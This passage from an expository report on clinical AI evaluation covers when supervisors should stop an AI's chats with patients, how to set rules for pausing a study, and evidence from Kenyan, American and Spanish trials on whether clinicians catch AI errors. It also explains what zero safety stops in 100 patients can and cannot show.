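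How early a supervisor must intervene depends on the harm. If an AI tells the woman with the cough that she might have cancer, the distress begins as soon as she reads it, so only review before release can prevent it. If it tells her to skip Thursday's visit, a supervisor who reads the message on Tuesday evening still has time to call her. If it tells her to take a double dose of a medicine now, the supervisor may have a few minutes. A team can list the worst things its AI could say, estimate how long each would take to cause harm, and base the review deadline on the shortest time.

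Supervisors also need to agree on the criterion, especially one as open as AMIE's "potential for clinical harm". A precise definition helps but doesn't remove all disagreement. When Vedadi and colleagues had three people mark individual medical advice in 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE dialogues, the three agreed 80% of the time. Before the study, supervisors could review a set of borderline transcripts, decide separately whether they would stop each chat, and discuss their disagreements.

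Authority means that the supervisor can stop the chat without asking anyone and without facing negative consequences. In the Boston study, the number of terminated chats was a primary outcome, so every safety stop would have counted against AMIE. There is no sign that this discouraged anyone from stopping a chat, but a protocol should state that supervisors will not be criticised for stops that turn out to be unnecessary. Supervisors should also practise stopping a chat with a colleague before doing it with a patient.

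### The question nobody asked

A supervisor can interrupt a bad sentence but not an omission, such as the AI never asking the woman with the cough about her calf. The AI could still ask in its next message, so there is no moment when the supervisor can say it has gone wrong. By the time it presents its conclusions, the supervisor has to remember the missing question without having seen it on the screen.

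AMIE's supervisors filled two gaps of this kind, which they could do because they were still on the call with the patient.

A physician who reviews a finished chat is worse off. In the g-AMIE trial, each scenario came with ten "red flag" symptoms, which can point to something serious. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, while the two groups of clinicians covered only 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so not every gap was a mistake. Reviewers approved a message in 56 of the 60 g-AMIE cases, but they complained in interviews that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly. A reviewer who wanted to ask one more question had to request a new consultation or do without the answer.

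For each common complaint, the team can write a short list of questions that the AI must ask, and software can check that it has asked them before it gives its assessment. The draft note can distinguish "patient has no leg swelling" from "not asked about leg swelling", since a note that doesn't mention the leg could mean either. The reviewer's screen can include a button for sending the patient one more question. None of this helps with a question nobody thought to list, which is a good reason to keep the doctor's examination afterwards.

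The right to stop the chat also can't prevent harm that develops afterward. The patient may get worse overnight, misunderstand a correct sentence, or leave out a symptom even when the AI asks about it. The supervisor may also share the AI's mistake and so take the error for good advice.

### Who can stop what

Supervisors, patients, the clinic and the people who monitor the study all need a right to stop the AI, because each notices different problems.

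| Who | What they can notice | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own distress, symptoms and doubts | Their own participation |
| Supervisor | An error in the chat they are watching | That chat |
| Clinic | Complaints, missed visits, overworked staff, later emergencies | Use of the AI at the clinic |
| Study monitors | Patterns across all patients and sites | The whole study |

The patient's right to stop the AI should be the easiest to use, and patients should be able to use it without giving a reason. Alan asked patients whether they wanted to start with Mo or wait for a doctor, and 81 of the 421 who answered chose the doctor. If a patient didn't answer within 15 minutes, a GP took over. This right protects patients' freedom to refuse much better than it protects their health, because a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to leave the chat.

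The clinic can notice problems that no single supervisor would. If three patients in a week tell the receptionist that they have stopped taking their blood pressure tablets, something is wrong, even if each chat looked harmless. The clinic should be able to switch the AI off for its own patients without the developer's agreement, and staff should know whom to call to do this.

Study monitors review the accumulated results. In the Boston study, study staff at the hospital did this during the planned pause after ten patients. In a larger trial, it makes sense to give the job to people who work for neither the developer nor the study team, since both have reasons to want the study to continue.

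Anyone with the right to stop the AI should be able to do so without someone else's agreement. Restarting it should be harder. A supervisor might stop a chat in seconds, but a clinic that has switched the AI off after a serious error should seek the monitors' agreement before switching it back on.

### What has to happen after a stop

When the AI is stopped, the patient may be worried or unwell, so someone has to speak to them straight away, explain why the chat ended, and correct anything false or dangerous that they have already read. In Boston, the supervisor was already on the call and could do this by turning on the microphone. In a study without a call, staff need the patient's phone number, and also their current location in case they have to send an ambulance. One of the Boston patients turned out to be in another state on the day of her video visit, so staff can't assume they know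 where a patient is.

The supervisor then hands the patient over to a named clinician, who confirms that they have taken on the case. An email to a shared inbox isn't enough, because it might go unread over a weekend. The clinician should get the transcript and a sentence or two on what went wrong. The AI should stay off for that patient until the clinician has spoken to them. Mo never resumed a conversation after a GP had stopped it.

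The next step is a report to the study team, which should record which criterion the session met, how long the AI had been wrong before anyone noticed, what the patient had read by then, and which version of the model was running. Someone should also search earlier chats for the same error, because a fault in a model or its instructions can affect many patients. The ethics board, and sometimes a regulator, will have its own deadlines for reporting serious events.

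### When to halt the whole study

One stopped chat may be bad luck, but several may mean that the AI is unsafe. People who have worked on a study for years find it hard to judge this fairly partway through, so the team should write the rule for judging this before the study starts.

Suppose the rule is to pause if 2 or more of the first 20 patients have a harmful event. If each patient has the same chance p of such an event, independently of the others, the chance of a pause is

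P = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

The two terms subtracted from 1 are the chance of no event and the chance of exactly one. If the true rate is 1%, these are 81.8% and 16.5%, so the rule would pause the study unnecessarily about 1.7% of the time. If the true rate is 15%, the rule would pause the study about 82% of the time.

The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one.

| Pause if this many of the first 20 are harmed | True rate 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
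|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | 64% | 88% | 96% |
| 2 or more | 1.7% | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 8% | 32% | 60% |

No rule based on 20 patients reliably separates a safe AI from a dangerous one. The strictest rule misses only 4% of studies in which the AI harms 15% of patients, but it also interrupts almost a fifth of studies in which the AI harms 1%. The middle rule rarely interrupts a study without cause, but it lets the study continue 18% of the time when the true rate is 15%. At that rate, if nobody checked again, the AI would harm 12 of the next 80 patients on average.

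A false alarm delays the study by a few weeks and takes up some staff time, whereas a missed alarm harms patients' health. This is a reason to use the stricter rule for pausing a study, as opposed to ending it for good, particularly if the harm is serious. A team studying a milder harm, such as an unnecessary blood test, could reasonably choose a looser rule.

Checking repeatedly also makes a pause more likely. If the team applies the middle rule to five successive batches of 20 patients, the chance of at least one pause rises from 26% to 78% when the true rate is 5%. The chance of a needless pause rises from 1.7% to about 8% when the true rate is 1%.

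The choice of which events the rule counts may matter more than the threshold. Good supervision prevents most harm, so a rule that counts only harmed patients may not pause a study of a dangerous AI. Suppose the AI makes a potentially harmful error with 15% of patients, 20% of these errors go uncorrected, and 10% of the uncorrected ones cause harm. The harm rate is then 0.3%, and the rule would pause about one study in 600. If it counted every potentially harmful error, including those that a supervisor corrected, it would pause 82% of studies. Counting all these errors also shows what might happen without the supervisor. Errors are more common than harms, so the team has to choose a separate threshold for them.

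The rest of the rule should leave as little as possible to argue about later. It should specify:

- what counts as an event, and who decides without a stake in the result
- whether the 20 patients are those who started a chat or those who finished it (starting is better, because a stopped chat is never finished)
- how long after the chat an event still counts
- which single events, such as a death or a missed emergency, trigger a pause on their own
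- what happens to patients who have already booked a chat
- who decides on a restart, and what evidence they need

The pause should begin at the second event, even if that is the sixth patient. Waiting for the twentieth patient would needlessly put 14 more people at risk.

Harms that appear late are a problem for any such rule. The Boston team completed about three chats a week and reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the chat. At that rate, about 25 more patients would have used AMIE before the twentieth patient's review was due. A phone call two days after each chat would reveal some harms sooner, but it would miss a wrong diagnosis that takes weeks to discover.

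A planned pause after the first patients deals with part of this, because it happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. It gives slow harms time to appear before more patients are exposed, and the team doesn't have to decide whether a worrying event is serious enough to pause the test. Alan did a version of this with Mo, opening it first to its own employees, then to a small share of members under specially trained GPs, and then to half of its members. It moved to the next stage only after meeting set targets for safety and stability. Utah's prescription pilot also proceeds in phases, with a different kind of review in each.

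The pause has to be long enough to be useful. If patients' outcomes take eight weeks to emerge, a one-week pause lets the team check the transcripts and the supervision, but not what happened to the patients. A team that can't wait eight weeks could restart slowly, with a few patients a week, until the results from the first group are in.

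## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Few clinics could assign a second physician to every chat, so in ordinary use the clinician who receives the AI's suggestion is the main check on it. If that clinician accepts everything the AI suggests, its suggestions are hardly safer than autonomous decisions. A team testing the AI therefore has to measure how clinicians respond to its suggestions, especially the wrong ones.

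### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. In the first version, the officer pressed a button to send the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returned possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. All of this advice was a suggestion that the officer could use or ignore.

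In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The panel read the officer's original notes, the AI's advice and the final notes.

It found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. The officer appeared to have followed the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. So 67 harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final notes at least in part. In the model R = e × m × a, that would put m, the share of errors that nobody corrects, at 58%, give or take nine percentage points.

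The AI's advice also helped officers remove risks. Before they consulted it, 547 of the notes (37%) contained a safety concern. After seeing its advice, officers removed a risk fully in 67 cases and partly in 51, or 118 in all. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully resolved, but its results section gives this split.) In another 362 cases, the officer kept the risky plan despite helpful advice from the AI. Officers thus acted on 118 of 480 pieces of helpful advice, or about 25%. Agweyu and colleagues put this figure at 22%, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful guidance than helpful guidance.

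A less alarming explanation may be the way followed advice was counted. In 62% of the consultations, officers changed nothing in response to the AI. Helpful advice counts as followed only if the officer changes something, but harmful advice can count even if the officer changes nothing, because the AI sometimes endorsed a mistake already in the notes. When the researchers later audited the 37 cases the panel had rated as major concerns, most involved omissions like this. An officer who never read the advice would therefore appear to have ignored every helpful suggestion and followed every endorsement of a mistake.

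The mistake goes uncorrected whether a clinician trusts the AI too much or ignores it, but the first clinician needs to be more sceptical and the second needs a reason to read the AI's output.

The counts also can't establish whether the tool made care safer overall. More risks were removed (118) than added (67), but both totals combine minor and serious risks, and the review had no comparison group. Officers used the tool in 47% of all consultations and may have used it more often in difficult cases. Judgments of harm were partly subjective, and one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patients hurt by the harmful advice.

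### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Penda then changed the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which reports on nearly 40,000 visits and has several authors from Penda, describes a version that runs in the background whenever the officer reaches a key step, such as entering a diagnosis. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for advice, and red for something the officer needs to review.

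Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, describes treating a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, an NPR report on WEMU. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this version in the same 16 clinics from April to July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer couldn't realistically switch between working with and without the AI. Of the 103 officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same records system without it. The officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients, none of whom needed emergency stabilisation or referral at screening.

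The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The AI group had eight more failures, but NPR reports the adjusted result as a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which could lead readers to think the group had fewer.

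The two results can differ in direction because the clinics had different proportions of patients in the AI group. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585. The table uses two invented clinics to show how this reversal could happen.

| Invented clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
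| High-risk patients | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) |
| Both together | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) | 168 of 5,000 (3.4%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet its overall result looks much worse because most of its patients attend the high-risk clinic. The adjusted result from Kenya is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because the researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

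They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. For a conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. For a fall from 2% to 1%, n is about 2,300. The researchers aimed for 9,000 patients in total, mainly because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so provide less information. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, n is about 10,800, nearly five times as many, so a trial like this one would need some 42,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

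The quality of care is easier to measure, and the six Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated it higher in the AI group. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher with the AI for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this kind of improvement in its title. But the physicians rated records, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

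### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission, terms used in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software auditing that also reviews research on people. If the AI wrongly attributes the woman's cough to a cold and the doctor agrees, the doctor has made an error of commission. An error of omission would be failing to look for a blood clot because the AI's list didn't include one.

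Researchers can measure the first kind by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

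Effects are often smaller in newer studies. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares how radiology residents managed breast imaging cases with correct and deliberately wrong AI estimates. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. This gap reflects both the benefit of correct estimates and the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm.

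A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They randomised each case to be done with or without an AI assistant. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, presumably because the same symptoms misled them and the AI. Seeing the suggestion therefore explains at most the difference of 17 percentage points, and even that could be chance (p = 0.09).

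The AI still helped overall in that study. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI and 62.3% without it. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. The doctors working without the AI also weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably made it look more useful than it would be in a clinic.

Doctors and AI can make the same mistakes, so a high rate of agreement between them, such as the one from Utah's prescription pilot, doesn't show that the doctors checked anything.

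Automation bias can also look too small when it is reported as a share of all readings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the AI was wrong 120 times. Pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120 readings, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, or 0.2% of all readings, they changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

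An AI's mistake can replace a correct diagnosis only when the pathologist would have been right without the AI. There were at most 39 such readings, made up of the 12 in which this happened and the 27 in which the pathologist didn't give the AI's wrong answer. The AI's mistake therefore replaced a correct diagnosis in at least 12 of 39 (31%).

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a similar proportion in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 736 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

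| Who was right at first | Cases | Physicians who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 (64%), to the AI's correct answer |
| Only the physician | 48 | 17 (35%), giving up their correct answer |

So an AI can raise average accuracy even though physicians accept about a third of the errors they could have caught. If these percentages stayed the same, the AI would correct more answers than it spoiled until the second row had about 1.8 times as many cases as the first. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a few spoiled answers about dangerous conditions could outweigh many corrected ones about harmless rashes.

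### What helps clinicians notice mistakes

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer seems to help somewhat. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this made people rely less on an AI's mistakes. But the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first and still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Writing down a first impression is still worthwhile because it takes little time and lets the team see later whether the AI changed a right answer or a wrong one.

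Giving clinicians more time could plausibly help them catch the AI's errors, but the evidence is indirect. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. In the Spanish simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, so even a two-minute check would take up a large part of a visit. Randomly giving some clinicians longer appointments would be an easy way to test whether more time helps.

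Limiting alerts to serious problems is another sensible precaution, since people learn to ignore a tool that raises false alarms. AI Consult uses a traffic light for this purpose. In the trial, officers fully or partly followed the advice in 77% of 1,000 red alerts. With the older version, they changed their notes in 38% of consultations, but the two figures don't show that the new design works better, because red alerts concern more serious problems.

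A green light is also risky because an officer may take it as confirmation that the patient is fine, when AI Consult has only read what the officer wrote down. If the officer never examined the woman's calf and wrote a note about a simple cold, the AI might show green.

### Whether showing the AI's reasoning helps

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians catch more errors when they can see how the AI reached its answer. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

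Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more encouraging result. They randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. Where the output was a list, the first item counts as the AI's diagnosis.

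| What the AI showed | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with short reasons | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step group did best, but its AI was also right more often. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another, limited to cases the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format, found no clear advantage. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning also followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown only a diagnosis.

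When the AI gave a list, radiologists tended to take the first item even when it was wrong, which suggests that offering several options does not necessarily make a clinician think harder. However, the first item was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and those cases may have misled radiologists even without the AI.

Sources can also mislead physicians. In the dermatology study, when the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought no source supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when they found the sources convincing (77% against 34%). The researchers didn't randomise the sources, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to find them convincing.

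An explanation probably helps most when checking it is easier than solving the whole case, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research that supports this. Njeri could use a stethoscope to check the alert about the boy's heart. A page of fluent reasoning about why a cough is probably a cold gives a doctor much more to read without pointing to anything the doctor can examine. g-AMIE's review screen at least lets physicians check the draft note against what the patient said.

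### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians already turn down a lot of good AI advice, and making them more suspicious of AI risks making them turn down more. The panel in the Kenyan trial rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed, but judged the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. Even if those 716 included all 82 of the other alerts and all 195 cases in which the officer followed the advice fully, that leaves at least 439 cases in which officers ignored good advice or followed only part of it without a good reason.

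Some of those officers may have had reasons that the panel couldn't see, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Past experience with the tool may also matter. In the earlier review, Agweyu and colleagues note that clinicians lost confidence when AI Consult gave advice that didn't fit their clinics, for example by recommending tests they didn't have or flagging an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

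Doctors in richer countries have also failed to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised physicians to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. Some physicians using GPT-4 may have rejected good answers, and others may not have asked the right questions. GPT-4 is now old, but a newer model wouldn't help a physician who doesn't use its answers.

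Results from real clinics can be hard to interpret for this reason. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the AI's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

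The same problem affects a 2025 comparison by Zeltzer and colleagues, whose results Brodeur and colleagues consider promising for an intake tool. It retrospectively compared an AI's recommendations with physicians' in virtual urgent care visits where the AI had questioned patients first. This comparison can't show how well physicians catch errors. If the physician's plan differs from the AI's, the physician may have rejected the AI's plan or never looked at it, and if the two match, the physician may have copied it or reached the same conclusion independently. The AI also combined conventional prediction models with fixed rules, so its error rate is weak evidence about a system like AMIE.

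### Suggestions nobody reads

Clinicians have to read the AI's notes to catch its errors or benefit from its advice. In 16 of the 60 surveys from Boston, clinicians had not read AMIE's notes before the visit. At visits with residents, the team sent the transcript only to the resident, not to the senior physician who oversaw the final plan.

An unread list of diagnoses becomes dangerous when someone assumes the doctor has read it. If AMIE had noted a possible blood clot and the patient assumed the doctor knew, the warning could have sat in an inbox until the appointment. Anything urgent therefore needs the same confirmed handover as a stopped chat.

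Unread suggestions also make a trial less informative. Suppose a list of suggestions prevents 10 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits when clinicians read it, but 27% of them don't. The list then prevents only about seven errors per 1,000 visits. A trial needs nearly twice as many patients to detect this smaller effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect (1/0.73² ≈ 1.9).

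A team can reduce this problem by putting the list in the clinic's own record system and logging when each clinician opens it. The main result should still include cases where the clinician never opened the list. Clinicians who find time to read it may have quieter days or simpler patients, and their patients might do better for those reasons alone.

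## What zero safety stops in 100 patients shows

Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the Boston study that using AMIE before urgent care visits is "safe and feasible". Their main evidence for safety is that supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) also describes the study's goal as demonstrating safety through measures such as the number of interruptions. The lack of stops is good news, but it doesn't show how often supervisors would have to step in if thousands more patients used AMIE.

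### How high the true rate could be

Suppose every chat has the same chance p of a safety stop, independently of the others. The chance of no stops in n chats is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, statisticians usually look for the p at which a zero would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the true rate of safety stops were 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, a study of 100 chats would have a 5% chance of recording none. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller.

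The rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, is a shortcut for this calculation. It comes from taking the natural logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so −np ≈ −3. With no events in 100 patients, the limit is about 3%, and with none in 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

The table shows how often a study would record no stops at various true rates.

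| True rate of stops | No stops in 100 chats | No stops in 1,000 chats | No stops in 3,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 0.3% | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |

If an AI needed a safety stop in 1 of every 100 chats on average, a study the size of Boston's would still have a 37% chance of recording none. AMIE's true rate may be far below 3%, but 100 chats without a stop can't rule out any rate below that. If all 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study had included a chat with AMIE, a rate near 3% would have meant about 43 stops.

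Some papers would give a limit of 3.6% for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

The limit applies to the average rate across everyone in the study, so it is looser for any smaller group. About 38 of the patients said they were 50 or older. Zero stops in 38 chats is compatible with a stop rate of up to 7.6%, and older patients have the longest medication lists and the most complicated histories.

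The number of patients also depends on which chats are counted. A chat that a supervisor stops is never completed, so a team that looked only at completed chats would find no stops even if there had been some. The Boston team accounted for all 114 patients who started a chat, and it attributed none of the 14 incomplete chats to a safety stop. But two of the 14 patients left the study because they raised a pregnancy or a mental health concern during the chat. Their exits didn't count as safety stops, although an AI on general release would have had to deal with both patients.

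### How many patients it takes to rule out a rare harm

The rule of three also gives the number of patients a team needs. Ruling out an event rate above p takes about 3/p patients with no events, so ruling out a serious harm rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients with no serious harm. If one of them is seriously harmed, the team needs about 4,700 patients in total to reach the same conclusion.

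At the Boston study's pace, 3,000 chats would take nearly 20 years. If each chat took 45 minutes of a supervising physician's time, supervision would total 2,250 hours. Live supervision of every chat is therefore a poor way to look for rare harms, though it protects the patients in the study well.

Comparing two rates takes many more patients than setting a limit on one. A conventional trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI doubles the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000. WEMU reports Mateen's figure of 139,000 for the Kenyan tool, which is large for the same reason.

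Some kinds of research can enrol large numbers of people. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a study that randomised 13,917 consenting people to one of five experimental AI agents, which interviewed them about their symptoms. But the study compared the agents with one another, so it can't show whether any of them is safer than ordinary care.

A team with a few hundred patients can learn more by counting more common events, such as dangerous errors that someone corrected in time. It can keep monitoring for rare harms after the study, when many more patients use the system.

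### Why a stop is not a harm

The 3% limit applies to stops. A supervisor who doesn't notice a dangerous error doesn't stop the chat, so the error isn't in the count. If d is the share of chats with an error that should lead to a stop, and s is the share of those chats that supervisors actually stop, the stop rate is d × s. The limit on dangerous errors is then

d ≈ 3% / s

If supervisors catch half of the dangerous errors, the limit is 6%, and if they catch a fifth, it is 15%. If they catch none, a study will never record a stop for a dangerous error, so zero stops sets no limit.

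Nobody has measured s for AMIE's supervisors. A team could estimate it before a study by having supervisors watch simulated chats, some of which contain a dangerous mistake, without telling them which ones. If a supervisor stops 18 of 20 chats with a dangerous mistake, zero safety stops in the later study would be much more convincing.

Corrections are more informative than stops. Reported counts of Boston chats in which the supervisor corrected or added something range from three to six. If the count was six in 98, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 13%.

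Included Health, an American virtual care company, counted errors when it tested its own AI assistant. Physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read all of the assistant's clinical interactions every day for seven weeks. They judged 96% of the reviewed responses clinically accurate, and the company reports that none led to a diagnosis or an unaddressed safety risk. The software that sorted patients' questions by risk handled 80% of them appropriately. The company was assessing its own product, but its staff could use the errors to see what to fix, which a count of zero safety stops wouldn't have shown them.

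Harm can also appear after the chat. The Boston team read patients' records eight weeks later, but did so to establish the final diagnosis. To support a claim about harm, researchers should search the same records for emergency visits, admissions and delayed diagnoses, and have someone judge whether the AI contributed.

### How being watched affects the results

People often behave differently when they know they are being observed, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may have improved both AMIE's performance and its ratings. If being observed made patients less likely to challenge AMIE, safety stops would also be rarer in the study than in ordinary use.

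Observation could also have made AMIE look worse. A patient who would tell a chatbot in private about heavy drinking or a sexual problem may leave it out when a doctor is watching, and AMIE would then take a poorer history. The study can't show which effect was larger.

The supervisors affected the patients' ratings in another way. Patients filled in the survey only after the supervisor's debrief, so the improvement in their attitudes to AI followed both a chat with AMIE and a conversation with a physician. A later study could give half of the patients the survey before the debrief, as long as this doesn't delay an urgent correction.

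Patients also received $25 for the chat, later raised to $50. The payment probably didn't change the diagnoses, but it may have made patients more tolerant of technical problems and a little more generous in their ratings.

### What the missing control group leaves open

Without a control group, nobody knows how many stops are normal. If the same supervisors had watched nurses take 100 histories by text chat and stopped none, AMIE would look as safe as the nurses by this measure. If they had stopped two, AMIE might look safer, although two stops in 100 could easily be chance.

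The same applies to the two patients who missed their visits. Two in 100 seems low, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a study may be unusually reliable. To find out whether AMIE affects attendance, the team would have to compare these patients with similar volunteers who didn't use it.

Schaekermann announced the Lancet version under a title suggesting that AI could improve patient-physician relationships. In interviews, the clinicians described better-prepared patients and quicker rapport. Their accounts are a good reason to test the idea, but the clinicians knew which patients had used AMIE and may have expected a difference.

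### Two models and younger patients

The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash also weakens the result. Each model accounts for only about half of the chats, and zero stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 5.8%. If Flash is slightly worse, as the team expected, the combined results overstate Flash's performance and understate Pro's.

Results for one version of AMIE also don't automatically apply to the next. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a version that sees and hears people over video and guides them through parts of a physical examination. Google tested it with actors in 300 live consultations. It can make mistakes that a text chatbot can't, such as misjudging how ill someone looks, so the absence of safety stops in Boston is weak evidence about this version's safety.

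The volunteers were younger than the clinic's usual patients, and staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Both probably made safety stops rarer and diagnoses easier.

### When the AI influences the correct answer

Researchers score a diagnostic AI by comparing its answer with a reference diagnosis, which they treat as correct. The comparison is fair only if the AI did not influence the reference diagnosis, but in the Boston study it may have done so.

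Suppose AMIE lists bronchitis as a possible cause of the woman's cough. Her doctor reads the list, finds nothing alarming and writes "bronchitis" in the record. The cough clears up by itself. Eight weeks later, the panel finds no other explanation in the record and accepts bronchitis as the final diagnosis, so AMIE's answer is marked correct. But the cause may have been mild asthma, which neither AMIE nor the doctor considered. The panel didn't see AMIE's output, but that doesn't prevent this error if the output has already influenced the record.

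The list can also influence a doctor who never opened the transcript, because patients saw it too, and some probably arrived saying they might have bronchitis.

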